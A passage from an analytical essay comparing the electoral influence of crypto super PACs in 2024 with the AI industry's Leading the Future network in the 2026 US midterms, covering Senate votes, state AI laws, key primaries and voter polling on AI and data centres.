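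The GENIUS Act fits the fear explanation better. Nearly half of House Democrats and 18 Democratic senators voted for it. American Banker's *Stablecoin bill fails procedural vote as Democrats back out* reported that Elizabeth Warren and Maxine Waters, the senior Democrats on the two relevant committees, had struggled to keep their party united on crypto after an election in which the industry helped unseat Brown. They succeeded once, in May 2025, when Democrats blocked the bill in the Senate by 49 votes to 48. Less than two weeks later, after further negotiation, enough Democrats changed sides to let it proceed.

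But the GENIUS Act was also an easier bill to support. It covered only stablecoins, and Democrats could argue that some rules for them were better than none. We can't tell from the vote alone whether lawmakers were persuaded by the bill or afraid of the super PACs.

### The CLARITY Act in the Senate

By September 2026 the industry had much more money and the midterms were seven weeks away, so this was when fear was most likely to sway lawmakers' votes. *The Big Crypto Whiff* (Davis-Diver, 2026) reported "regular threats of an Ohio repeat" from the industry before the vote. The motion failed 49 to 50 (U.S. Senate, *Roll Call Votes 119th Congress*, 2026).

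No Democrat voted to advance the CLARITY Act. Jon Ossoff voted against the motion even though he was up for re-election in Georgia, a closely divided state, and had as much reason as anyone to fear a late advertising campaign. Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego had each received about $10 million in help from Fairshake in 2024. Both had supported the GENIUS Act, but they did not support this motion.

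Gallego and Angela Alsobrooks of Maryland had been the only Democrats to vote for the bill in committee in May. CryptoSlate's *CLARITY Act momentum slows to a crawl as lawmakers clash* reported that Gallego warned at the time that he was "not afraid to vote no" on the floor. A committee vote like this lets a senator stay on good terms with the industry without committing to support the bill in the final vote.

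CBS News' *Senate fails to advance Clarity Act amid Democratic concerns about crypto bill* (2026) reports that four Republicans voted against the bill, but only three of them opposed it. Thom Tillis of North Carolina switched his vote to no at the last minute so that Republican leaders could bring the bill back later. The other three, including Susan Collins of Maine, were worried about its effect on lending by community banks. Counting Tillis, the bill had 50 supporters and needed ten Democrats. No Democrats voted for it, even though 78 had backed the House version.

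The bill became harder for Democrats to support while it was in the Senate. In September 2025, twelve Democratic senators demanded ethics rules to limit conflicts of interest. By January 2026 the committee's draft had weakened the ethics language, and by May the language was gone. Meanwhile, a financial disclosure showed that Trump had taken in about $1.2 billion from crypto businesses in one year. The White House offered new ethics language shortly before the vote, but it didn't win over any Democrats. The Contrarian's *CLARITY Act Fails in the Senate* (2026) calls Trump's profits the main obstacle and lobbying by banks another.

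In terms of the invented example, a vote for the industry had become a vote for the president's private income, and it would now hurt senators much more with voters at home. Democrats were also safer because there were so many of them. Fairshake could not have run a campaign like Ohio's against 46 senators, and two-thirds of the Senate wasn't up for election in 2026 anyway. The lost races of November can't explain the vote, because they came afterwards, but they would give senators less to fear the next time.

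### Brown's change of tone

The clearest sign of influence may be that Brown softened his position on crypto before his 2026 campaign, while he was out of office. The $40.1 million in ads against him very likely had something to do with it. He may have hoped to avoid another such ad campaign, or at least to give the industry no reason for one.

Others softened too. According to Axios, Republicans noticed that Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, had become less sceptical of crypto. Chris Pappas of New Hampshire, whose Stand With Crypto grade had improved so quickly, had voted against two crypto bills in 2024, and his spokesperson still talked about safeguards and consumer protection.

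Politicians give up little by softening their tone. Schumer didn't vote to advance the CLARITY Act, and Brown had no vote to cast. Fairshake attacked Brown even though he had softened his tone, and his victory then suggested to other critics that they could survive such an attack. Both the attack and the victory give critics less reason to give in.

Fear also works poorly as a means of influence when a network looks partisan. Chamon and Kaplan class a committee as partisan if at least 75% of its donations go to one party. By the rough count of its 2026 spending above, 73% of Fairshake's money helped Republicans. The two measures differ because Chamon and Kaplan counted direct gifts to House candidates, but a Democrat could still reasonably doubt that a pro-crypto vote would earn protection in a close race.

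### Federal preemption fails three times

The AI donors' one consistent demand is federal preemption, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). In May 2025, the House passed a budget bill that would have preempted state AI laws by banning their enforcement for ten years, but the Senate removed the ban on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Leading the Future's lead committee registered six weeks later, so the defeat was a reason for creating the network and can't be used to measure its power.

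In November 2025, Republican leaders in Congress tried again to preempt state AI laws (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). They hoped to attach preemption to the annual defence bill, which Congress always passes, but too many members of both parties opposed it. By this time the network had money and had threatened to use it. Trump then signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court. An order can't cancel a state law by itself, so the industry still needed Congress.

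The third attempt offered more to opponents. On June 4, 2026, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft that would override state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In return, the leading AI developers would face audits twice a year. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that House Democrats rejected the 269-page draft within hours. Labour unions and consumer groups also opposed it, and a safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

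| Attempt | Length of the freeze on state laws | New duties for AI developers | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Budget bill, 2025 | Ten years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| Defence bill, late 2025 | Never settled | Never settled | Leaders dropped it |
| Obernolte–Trahan draft, June 2026 | Three years | Audits twice a year | No Senate vote by December 1, 2026 |

Trahan's name on the draft gave preemption the Democratic sponsor it badly needed. No evidence connects her decision to the network's money, and a Democrat could see a three-year freeze as a fair trade for audits. The freeze had also shrunk from ten years to three in the year the industry began spending heavily. If the money was frightening lawmakers into giving the industry what it wanted, the offers should have improved for the industry.

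Dozens of AI bills were pending in September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). But the Senate's list of recorded votes from mid-July to December 1 includes none on an AI preemption bill. The vote closest to the industry's interests, on September 30, was on whether to take up a bill that would have set a federal standard for recovering the cost of grid upgrades that serve very large electricity users, such as data centres. The motion got 57 votes, three short of the 60 needed.

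### States went ahead

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, before Leading the Future existed. Governor Kathy Hochul had not yet decided whether to sign it when the network named Alex Bores, one of the bill's sponsors, as its first target. Hochul signed the bill in December, but only after the legislature agreed to changes, including a cut in the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The industry gained from this, but technology companies had also lobbied Hochul directly, and it is impossible to separate their effect from the super PAC's.

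Illinois adopted SB 315 in July 2026, four months after the network's Democratic affiliate, Think Big, spent $2.5 million on two congressional primaries there. It is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large AI developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Despite this spending, Illinois lawmakers went further than New York had.

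Think Big spent its money on races for Congress, whose members don't vote on state laws, so a state lawmaker with no plans to run for Congress had little reason to expect an attack. Illinois's governor, JB Pritzker, also had little to fear because he is a billionaire who pays for his own campaigns. State politicians who want a seat in Congress, as Bores did, have more to lose.

Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah's House, has spoken openly about the pressure. He proposed a law to make AI companies more transparent, and the White House pressed him to drop it. He instead campaigned against AI super PACs and technology billionaires, and won his race for the state Senate. He intends to keep working on AI policy there, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*.

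Fiefia's example shows that lawmakers can resist, but not how often they do. A lawmaker who defies an unpopular industry can boast about it to voters, while one who drops a bill to avoid an attack has good reason to give a different explanation.

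## What did Leading the Future's spending achieve in 2026?

Leading the Future's super PACs were on the winning side in most of the races they entered in 2026, and Alex Bores, the only candidate they attacked, lost his primary. But the man who beat him had co-sponsored the AI safety law that Bores had backed. And Darline Graham of South Carolina, the candidate they spent the most to support, lost a Senate seat that Republicans had held for decades.

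The network spent $37.6 million across 50 races, according to Citation Needed's final count. Other totals are lower mainly because they stop earlier. WYSU (2026), a public radio station, reported $23.5 million on June 22, the day before Bores's primary, and Citation Needed's *Networks* listed $24.7 million in early July. All these figures exclude state races and issue ads from the network's nonprofit arm, Build American AI. In May, for example, the network endorsed 16 state legislators, all Republicans, and supported them through Build American AI without having to disclose the cost.

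### The record by type of race

The table covers 15 candidates, who account for 60% of the money. Forecasters rarely rate primaries, so the table lists a primary as competitive if no incumbent was running. This makes the network's record look slightly better than it was, because some of those primaries had a clear favourite. The general-election ratings are from the Cook Political Report, as recorded in Citation Needed's *Elections* in late October. American Mission's figures are mostly from the first half of the year, so a few may be slightly low.

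| Race | Candidate | $ million | Standing beforehand | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Safe seats** | | | | |
| New York 15th | For Ritchie Torres (D) | 1.12 | Incumbent, solid Democratic seat | Won |
| Georgia 14th, special election | For Clay Fuller (R) | 0.69 | Strongly Republican seat | Won |
| Oregon 4th, primary | For Val Hoyle (D) | 0.29 | Incumbent | Won with 78% |
| **Competitive primaries** | | | | |
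| New York 12th | Against Alex Bores (D) | 8.16 | Open seat | Bores lost |
| Illinois 2nd | For Jesse Jackson Jr. (D) | 1.43 | Open seat | Lost |
| Illinois 8th | For Melissa Bean (D) | 1.14 | Open seat | Won |
| Georgia 1st | For Jim Kingston (R) | 0.96 | Open seat | Won |
| Texas 10th | For Chris Gober (R) | 0.75 | Open seat | Won |
| Kentucky Senate | For Andy Barr (R) | 0.68 | Open seat, endorsed by Trump | Won, 64% to 28% |
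| Texas 19th | For Tom Sell (R) | 0.58 | Open seat | Won runoff, 66% to 34% |
| Texas 8th | For Jessica Steinmann (R) | 0.51 | Open seat | Won |
| North Carolina 1st | For Laurie Buckhout (R) | 0.51 | Democratic-held seat | Won, then lost in November |
| Alabama Senate | For Barry Moore (R) | 0.33 | Open seat | Won |
| Georgia 10th | For Houston Gaines (R) | 0.26 | Open seat, endorsed by Trump | Won |
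| **Competitive general election** | | | | |
| South Carolina Senate | For Darline Graham (R) | 5.2 | Toss-up or leaning | Lost |

The results by group are:

| Group | Races won | Win rate | Money on the winning side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe seats | 3 of 3 | 100% | $2.1 million of $2.1 million (100%) |
| Competitive primaries | 10 of 11 | 91% | $13.9 million of $15.3 million (91%) |
| Competitive general election | 0 of 1 | 0% | $0 of $5.2 million (0%) |
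| All 15 | 13 of 15 | 87% | $16.0 million of $22.6 million (71%) |

Spending against Bores makes up more than a third of the total in the table. Without it, the share of money spent on the winning side falls from 71% to 54%. The candidates the network backed did less well per dollar than its overall record suggests.

Much of the remaining $15 million went to incumbents and other favourites. White found that crypto and AI super PACs together won every race they were already expected to win, so the network's win rate across all 50 races is probably at least as high as in the table. The network's unsuccessful spending on Graham and Jackson came to $6.6 million, so at most 82% of its money was on the winning side.

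The table omits one competitive seat, Montana's 1st District, where American Mission spent at least $590,000 on Republican Aaron Flint, mostly before his June primary. The general election there was still too close to call on the morning of November 4.

### The early primaries

The network's first results came in March. In Texas, Gober and Steinmann won their nominations, and Sell reached a runoff, which he won in May. Texas Tribune (2026) credited American Mission with helping three candidates win crowded Republican primaries. The third was apparently Jace Yarbrough, on whom the committee had spent about $129,000. In North Carolina, Buckhout won the Republican nomination to challenge Democratic congressman Don Davis.

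By April, the network was claiming success. *AI-backed super PAC expands into multiple GOP primaries after claiming early wins* (Pack and Steinhauser, 2026), a Fox News article, reported that the network had announced another $1.5 million for three Republicans running in Republican-held districts. On May 19, four more of its candidates won primaries.

Some of these margins were so large that the ads can hardly have decided the race. Barr won by 36 points, but he also had Trump's endorsement and nearly $8 million from crypto committees, more than ten times what American Mission spent on him. Sell won his runoff by 32 points. The ads are more likely to have made a difference for Gober, because American Mission paid for nearly half of the advertising supporting him and voters in a crowded primary had little else to go on. Even so, the network may simply have picked the strongest candidate.

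Two Illinois races are unusually easy to compare. Think Big backed Jackson and Bean, both former members of Congress seeking open seats in the Chicago area in elections held on the same day. On February 13, it reported two purchases of $555,568 for Jackson and two of the same size for Bean, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*. Think Big spent another $278,000 on Jackson in March, but Jackson lost and Bean won.

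The money wasn't enough to guarantee a win, but it may still have helped both candidates, since they began from different positions. Jackson had resigned from Congress in 2012 and later went to prison for spending campaign money on himself, which ads can't easily make voters forget. Rival AI money doesn't explain his defeat. Public First's Democratic committee reported spending $1 million against him but then amended every item to zero.

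Purchases of about $556,000 became fairly standard. Think Big made similar ones for Rob Menendez of New Jersey, Jimmy Panetta of California and Ben McAdams of Utah, and American Mission made one for Jay Feely, a Republican in Arizona. Like Fairshake's $100,000 purchases in 2024, they suggest that the network often decided whom to support without working out how much each race needed.

### New York's 12th District

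Bores's primary drew far more AI money than any other race. By Sledge's count, the two rival networks spent $21.3 million on him, 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the year's primaries. Think Big spent $8.16 million of that, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), so Public First spent about $13.1 million supporting him.

Some accounts put Public First's share at about $15 million, which is probably too high. Citation Needed's July figures show that the network had spent $15.6 million supporting all Democrats. Filings show at least $2.8 million of that going to four others: Valerie Foushee, Colin Allred, Bob Brooks and a candidate in Ohio named Poindexter. That leaves at most

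$$15.6 - 2.8 = 12.8$$

million dollars for Bores, close to the $13.1 million implied by Sledge's figures. The $15 million may be Public First's total for all Democrats, or it may include other groups that supported Bores, such as Guardrails Alliance.

Micah Lasher, another member of the State Assembly, won. With 94% of ballot scanners reporting, he had 39.0% of the vote to Bores's 35.0%, according to PoliticsNY's *Micah Lasher wins NY-12 Democratic primary to succeed longtime Rep. Jerry Nadler* (2026). Jack Schlossberg, a grandson of President Kennedy, was third with 10.8%.

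Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, the state AI safety law that had made Bores a target, and he supported a moratorium on building data centres, so he was an unlikely choice for the AI industry. If the donors wanted a Manhattan representative who would vote to override state AI laws, they didn't get one. They may have cared more about making an example of Bores, the law's best-known sponsor.

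### Did the attack work?

Bores lost by four points, so he would have won if about one voter in 50 had switched from Lasher to him. An $8.2 million campaign could plausibly sway that many voters in a primary. The filing log in *The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections* (2026), a tracker critical of the industry, shows that the timing also favoured the attackers for most of the race.

| Filings up to | Think Big against Bores | Public First for Bores |
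| --- | --- | --- |
| Early May | $2.6 million | $1.9 million |
| June 1 | $4.1 million | $3.0 million |
| June 5 | $6.3 million | $3.5 million |
| June 13 | $6.8 million | $5.7 million |
| June 19 | $8.2 million | $8.3 million |
| Final total | $8.2 million | About $13.1 million |

Public First overtook Think Big in spending only in the last week. By then, many voters had been seeing attacks on Bores for months, and some had voted early. Public First's overall advantage of almost $5 million therefore overstates how much help he got.

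But the attack brought Bores attention and money. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He credited the backlash against the network with bringing Bores so close to winning. Bores told The Intercept that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of ...", according to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future, OpenAI-Linked Super PAC Network, Held Back* (2026).

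The polls are consistent with this account but don't prove it. By April, Bores was one of four candidates who led in polling, fundraising and local press coverage, according to Ballotpedia's *Micah Lasher (D) defeated Alex Bores (D), George Conway (D), Jack Schlossberg*. Think Big had by then spent about three times as much against him as Public First had spent for him, so the paid ads alone don't explain his rise. But in a field of eight, a candidate polling in single digits can be close to the front. Early polls also include many undecided voters, and a candidate's share can rise as they decide. Lasher ended up with even more of the vote than Bores. Calvin also sides with Bores on AI regulation.

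Factors other than AI could also explain Lasher's win. Jerry Nadler, the retiring congressman, endorsed him in February. Governor Kathy Hochul, for whom he had been policy director, also endorsed him, according to West Side Spirit's *Micah Lasher Clinches NY-12 Democratic Nomination in Crowded Race*. The district is the most heavily Jewish in the country, and the candidates' views on Israel were a key focus of the race, according to Jewish Insider's *Micah Lasher, experienced lawmaker with close ties to Jewish community, wins race* (2026). A candidate with those connections and endorsements would have been likely to win in most years.

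These explanations conflict less than they seem to, because each compares the result with a different hypothetical race. If Think Big had stayed out and Public First had still spent its $13 million, Bores would probably have done better and might well have won. But Public First exists to oppose Leading the Future, so it would have had little apparent reason to spend that much on a state legislator whom nobody was attacking. If both networks had stayed out, Bores would have avoided the attacks but also lost the $13 million and most of the national attention, and he would probably have finished further behind.

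The decision to attack Bores probably didn't lose him the seat, though the ads themselves may have lost him votes. One race isn't enough evidence to be sure, especially since no poll compared voters who saw the ads with those who didn't, and both sides bought more advertising as the vote approached.

Leading the Future didn't claim the result as a victory. When Axios asked, co-leader Josh Vlasto said only that the network would keep backing candidates who supported a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". Calvin took this as a sign that "they know they were not responsible for it". The network may also have avoided celebrating because that would have drawn attention to the AI money behind the ads, and because the new nominee supported the RAISE Act.

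### The turn to safe seats

The network stopped spending against candidates after June. By October 26 it had put $7.4 million into the general election, while reporting $34 million in cash. Sledge found that only 5% of the two AI networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That is about $3 million, since the networks had spent at least $58 million by then. Fairshake, by contrast, put almost half of its money into four such races.

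Stan, writing for The Next Web, cites a WIRED report that Leading the Future had spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats. Think Big's final list includes seven Democrats it had not yet supported on June 22, and it spent $3.0 million on them in total. Greg Stanton, Emilia Sykes, Steven Horsford, Jared Moskowitz and Marilyn Strickland, five of the seven, were sitting members of the House. Over the whole cycle, 14 of the 16 Democrats Think Big supported were current or former members of Congress.

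Such spending makes sense as a way to gain goodwill. In late May, American Mission reported spending $260,000 to support Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. About ten days later, he published a draft bill to override state AI laws. He was already writing the bill, so the money can't have prompted it, but other members would have seen that the network supports its allies.

The network's promises to Democrats were less reliable. In April it announced support for five House Democrats: Josh Gottheimer, Sam Liccardo, Yvette Clarke, Suhas Subramanyam and Jimmy Gomez. Only Clarke appears on Think Big's list of spending as of December 1.

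 The others may have had help from the nonprofit arm, whose spending is private.

Sledge attributes the retreat to public anger over data centres and jobs. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen told him that the companies "underestimated how much the public despises the data center buildout". The network had enough money to spend more on competitive races, and in July Axios still expected the biggest spending to come in the autumn. But the network also had reason to be cautious because Democrats were likely to win the House, and heavy spending to save Republicans would have angered the party that would then control the bills it cared about.

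Buckhout is the clearest example of the retreat. Leading the Future helped her win her primary, and by autumn her race was competitive. Guardrails Alliance, which supports stronger AI rules, then spent $612,000 against her. White lists no general-election spending by Leading the Future in her defence, and she lost.

### South Carolina

The exception to this caution followed Senator Lindsey Graham's death in the summer. American Mission had spent $374,286 supporting his re-election. At least ten Republicans then filed to run in the August 11 special primary, which had a campaign of only two weeks (Kinnard, 2026, *South Carolina Republicans line up to run in special primary*).

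Graham's sister Darline, who by then held his seat, won the runoff against Congressman Ralph Norman on August 25. She had President Trump's support and $1 million in help from a clean-energy super PAC, as Inside Climate News' *Super PAC Targeting Conservatives Against Clean Energy Touts Fifth Republican Primary Win* reported. American Mission also helped her, so it could reasonably claim a small part in her victory.

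In November she lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", as reported by Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs lost their biggest general election bet of the midterms*. The published sums for this race grew as filings arrived:

| Source | Spending for Darline Graham |
| --- | --- |
| Citation Needed, after the runoff | $1.2 million |
| White, November 4 | Nearly $4.1 million |
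| Stan, November 5 | $4.8 million |
| Citation Needed, final count | $5.2 million |

The final figure includes $2.5 million from Building the Future, the committee that appeared in October. The first figure already covered the runoff, so at least $4 million of the final figure was for the general election. That is about 40% of the network's general-election spending, so at most about 60% of that spending can have backed winners.

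Graham's defeat is weak evidence about whether the ads worked. Republicans also lost Senate races that year in Ohio, Iowa, Kansas and Texas, where Leading the Future was not a major spender. At the $1,900 per ad that Fairshake's affiliate paid in Ohio in 2024, $4 million would buy about 2,100 television ads, or roughly 500 in each of her state's four main markets. Sides and colleagues' estimates for Senate races imply that this many ads would add 0.2 to 0.3 points to Graham's share of the vote. An effect that small could have saved her only in an extremely close race, and it would not be detectable in the result.

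### The verdicts and the money left

Most journalists judged the network's year a failure. WIRED concluded that it hadn't really affected the midterms, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) said that pro-AI super PACs had struggled to turn spending into victories. WIRED's conclusion fits the evidence for November well, since the network spent little on competitive races. It is less certain for the primaries, where a few hundred thousand dollars may have decided a crowded race with little national coverage.

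In Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan also cites, most Republicans backed by either side of the AI fight lost. This is better evidence of how Republicans fared than of what AI money achieved, because Leading the Future and Public First want opposite things from Congress, and the Republicans they backed lost together in a very Democratic year. Public First nonetheless called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts".

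Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave one of the harshest verdicts in October, when he said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. OpenAI's president was among the network's largest donors. Altman spoke before the general election, but by then the network had spent heavily on attacking Bores, another supporter of the RAISE Act had won, and Congress still hadn't overridden state AI laws.

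Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million, according to WIRED. Citation Needed's page shows no cash remaining, which is hard to reconcile with the $34 million that the network reported in October. Build American AI may have more left than the super PACs. It had about $50 million at the end of August, when it announced a campaign for data centres in Kansas, Ohio and Wisconsin, according to Axios' *AI advocacy group launches data center push in battleground states* (2026). It has not said who donated that money or how much of it was spent.

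## Do voters respond to AI money differently from crypto money?

Voters cared more about AI in 2026 than they had about crypto in 2024, and the AI industry's opponents had far more money than crypto's opponents. But the election results don't show that voters punished candidates for AI money any more than for crypto money. Both networks lost competitive general elections in a year when Republicans were losing almost everywhere.

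Brad Carson, who co-leads the rival network Public First, predicted in January 2026 that the crypto super PACs' method would fail for AI. He told NOTUS that everyone already has a view on AI, so "you can’t just hope to co-opt a complacent public on it", and that Leading the Future was "not gonna be successful". Carson's job was to beat Leading the Future, so he would probably have said something like this anyway, but there is a serious theory behind his prediction.

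### Quiet politics

The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argued in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that business gets its way most often on matters the public ignores. When few voters are watching, a politician gains nothing by defying an industry. Lawmakers and reporters also rely on the industry's experts, because hardly anyone else understands the subject. Once many voters pay attention, politicians compete to be seen on their side, and the industry's expertise has less influence.

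Culpepper's main cases were the rules on hostile takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers there mostly got the rules they wanted, because voters had no interest in takeover law. Managers had more trouble getting the rules they wanted on executive pay, because it made voters angry.

Crypto regulation was a low-profile issue in 2024. The main dispute was over whether the SEC or the CFTC should be in charge. Most people who distrusted crypto could avoid it, and only 7% of adults in the Federal Reserve's household survey had held or used it in 2023.

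AI is harder to avoid than crypto. Parents worry about what chatbots do to children, and people who never use AI may still blame data centres for their electricity bills. In *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026), Andrew Mamo, who advised Democratic campaigns, describes young union members in Michigan who feared for careers they had just begun. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, ran focus groups in which people called data centres "soulless" buildings where nobody works. When someone explained that data centres also run GPS and Netflix, some participants replied that those already worked fine.

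However, Culpepper studied how governments write rules, not super PACs. His theory implies that lawmakers will be harder to win over on AI than on crypto, but not that voters will reject a candidate backed by AI money, especially if they don't know about the money. Leading the Future tried to keep attention off AI, a prominent issue, by leaving it out of its ads.

### How much did voters care?

Few pollsters asked about crypto as a voting issue in 2024. Voters in the main exit poll chose among five issues, and crypto was not one of them. In a six-state Harris poll commissioned by the crypto investment company Digital Currency Group, about one in five voters called crypto a major issue.

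Poll results on AI in 2026 range from almost no voters to more than half, depending on the question. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collects two October polls. Buchanan's firm, Cygnal, polled voters after the election. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) uses exit polls, and *AISN #85* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) cites a 56% figure, probably from the same survey.

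| Poll | Question | Share naming AI or data centres |
| --- | --- | --- |
| New York Times/Siena, October | Most important issue for your vote, free choice | Under 0.5% |
| Cygnal, November | What drove your vote | 1%, last on the list |
| Reuters/Ipsos, October | Most important problem facing the country | 3% |
| Exit polls, November | Whether it was a major factor in your vote | Over half |

Voters in the exit poll could call any number of issues a major factor, rather than naming only the most important one, so the figure for AI doesn't mean that it decided half of all votes. Corruption, the cost of living and the war with Iran all ranked higher on the same question.

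The exit poll is the most comparable to the Harris poll, because both let people call several issues major. In these polls, AI mattered to more than half of voters in 2026 and crypto to about a fifth in 2024. The real gap may be larger, because the sponsor of the crypto poll wanted a high number.

Americans' general attitudes to AI were negative. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64% of adults said development was too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said it was too slow. Our World in Data's *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive about AI* (2026) compared five surveys and found more negative than positive views in each. Fortune (2026) reported in March that AI was less popular than ICE, which had a net favorability of -18 points among voters.

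A small group of voters can still matter if it feels strongly. Carson has argued that politics is "about stitching together intense voters", and Hashim and colleagues point to gun safety and abortion, which few people name as their top issue but which can swing elections. Suppose that AI decides the vote of 1% of the electorate, and that these people split 75 to 25 for the Democrat when they would otherwise have split evenly. The Democrat's margin grows by

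$$1\% \times (75\% - 25\%) = 0.5 \text{ percentage points}.$$

Half a point would have been enough to change the result of the 2024 Michigan Senate race, which Elissa Slotkin won by 0.3 points. But it is a tiny part of the 17-point national swing between 2024 and 2026, and a tenth of Sherrod Brown's margin in Ohio.

Campaigns behaved as if AI influenced more votes than this. A party committee can't privately tell friendly super PACs what to advertise, so it posts its preferred messages on a public web page, often inside a red box. The Democrats' House campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in almost half of its red boxes for key races, usually to attack Republicans for supporting $80 billion in tax breaks for developers. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ad spending, ahead of crime. Some Republicans campaigned on the issue too, and one super PAC backed by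 President Trump attacked Democrats over their links to data centres.

Nothing comparable happened with crypto in 2024, when even the industry's own ads avoided the subject. Many campaign professionals, who had private polling, independently reached the same conclusion, though they can be wrong about what works.

### An opponent with money

Leading the Future also faced organised opposition from Public First, which has three super PACs: Jobs and Democracy for supporting Democrats, Defending Our Values for supporting Republicans, and a lead committee that can support either. By October the network had spent about $23 million in primaries and $1 million in the general election. More than half of the primary money supported Alex Bores, and roughly $7 million went into Republican races.

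AI super PACs of all kinds spent $79 million on House and Senate races, according to White's tracker, cited in *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Leading the Future spent $37.6 million, a little under half of that total.

Much of the opposing money also came from the AI industry. Anthropic said it gave $20 million to Public First's nonprofit because it didn't want to "sit on the sidelines" while others spent heavily against regulation, according to WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave the network another $1 million, Sledge reported.

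Anthropic's ban on using its gift for elections restricts the network less than it seems. If the $50 million or more that the nonprofit had in April included Anthropic's $20 million, about $30 million came from other donors. The nonprofit could use Anthropic's money for lobbying and issue ads, which would leave more of the other $30 million for elections. The ban would have prevented this only if the nonprofit had planned to spend nothing on lobbying or issue ads without the gift.

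Several smaller groups joined the fight. Guardrails Alliance supported Bores and opposed Laurie Buckhout in North Carolina. Tomorrow Together, which backs candidates who support rules for AI and data centres, won all six races it entered. (Its win rate is weak evidence of influence, as Fairshake's was.)

The most surprising opponent was Chris Larsen, who made his money in crypto and co-founded Ripple, one of Fairshake's two largest corporate donors. His committee, You Can Push Back, spent $3.3 million supporting Bores, the first target of Leading the Future, which was modelled on Fairshake.

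Fairshake seems to have faced nothing like this in 2024. Senator Elizabeth Warren's call for an "anti-crypto army" was a campaign slogan with no super PAC behind it. Consumer groups such as Public Citizen published reports about the network but didn't buy television time against it. Democrats spent tens of millions of dollars to save Brown that year, but they did it to keep a Senate seat and would have done the same whatever his opponent's position on crypto.

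A lawmaker has much less to fear if she expects a rival network to match every attack on her. Bores got that kind of help, though much of it came late. Few others could have counted on it, because Public First's super PACs had little money left after his primary.

### Attacks on the funder

In South Carolina, the Democrat Annie Andrews ran ads calling Darline Graham "Data Center Darline". According to Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), the ads mainly presented Graham as a puppet of the president who cared more about promoting his data centre than about the cost of living, rather than as a recipient of AI money. Leading the Future's millions made this charge easier to believe, but Andrews could have made it without them.

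Brown did just that in Ohio. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reports that he focused his campaign on data centres and called Jon Husted "the face of data centers". Husted's industry money came mainly from crypto. The attack suited Ohio, where 71% of people in a Bowling Green State University poll supported a temporary ban on building data centres. The attack also makes the state a poor test of how voters respond to crypto money alone.

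Some candidates did campaign directly against the donors, but crypto's targets in Illinois did this as well as Bores.

Some polling measures how people think they would react. Common Dreams' *Voters in Key States See AI Campaign Cash as More Politically Toxic* (2026) reported in October that voters in key states held AI money against a candidate more than AIPAC money. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* found that most people wanted strong rules for AI and that respondents were willing to vote against candidates over the issue. The institute opposes federal preemption, though it says it tried to word its questions neutrally.

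These polls and the disclosure experiments probably overstate the effect, because few voters are thinking about donors when they fill in a ballot. No published experiment seems to have tested the difference directly by showing voters the same candidate with AI donors, crypto donors or no industry donors.

### The ballot measures

The clearest votes on the industry itself were local. On November 3, voters decided 41 local ballot measures on data centres, and the side opposing development won 40. Voters approved 27 measures that restricted data centres or expressed opposition to them, and rejected 13 that would have helped developers, according to Mills. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected a proposed review requirement.

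More than half of the measures were in Ohio. Granville, Piqua and several other towns there banned data centres outright, while some, such as Sunbury, banned only those that use more than 25 megawatts. In Florida, Edgewater wrote a ban into its city charter (Merchant, *A generative election*, 2026).

Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and Republican areas in these votes. This is good evidence that the opposition is real and crosses party lines. But the towns weren't a random sample, since residents are most likely to force a vote where a project has already made them angry. Residents can also oppose a large, noisy building nearby without caring who funds a candidate for Congress.

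The exit polls suggest that many people separated their views on data centres from their vote. Most voters who opposed a data centre in their community backed Democrats, but most Republicans also opposed one and still voted overwhelmingly for Republican candidates. In Utah's June primary, Karianne Lisonbee, a state legislator, tried to make a proposed data centre a central issue against Congressman Blake Moore. Moore did not directly oppose the project, and he won, Axios reported.

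Newsweek argues that being pro-AI hurt members of Congress. It had scored every member from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster), and 13 of the first 15 House Republicans known to have lost were boosters. But Republicans are generally friendlier to data centres, averaging 3.64 on that subject against 1.97 for Democrats. If 80% of House Republicans were boosters, a random group of 15 would include at least 13 boosters about 40% of the time. Without the true share of boosters among House Republicans, the count can't separate the effect of being pro-AI from the effect of being a Republican in 2026.

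### Which explanation fits 2026?

At least three explanations could account for the year's results:

- AI is different: voters care about it, so AI money should do worse than crypto money.
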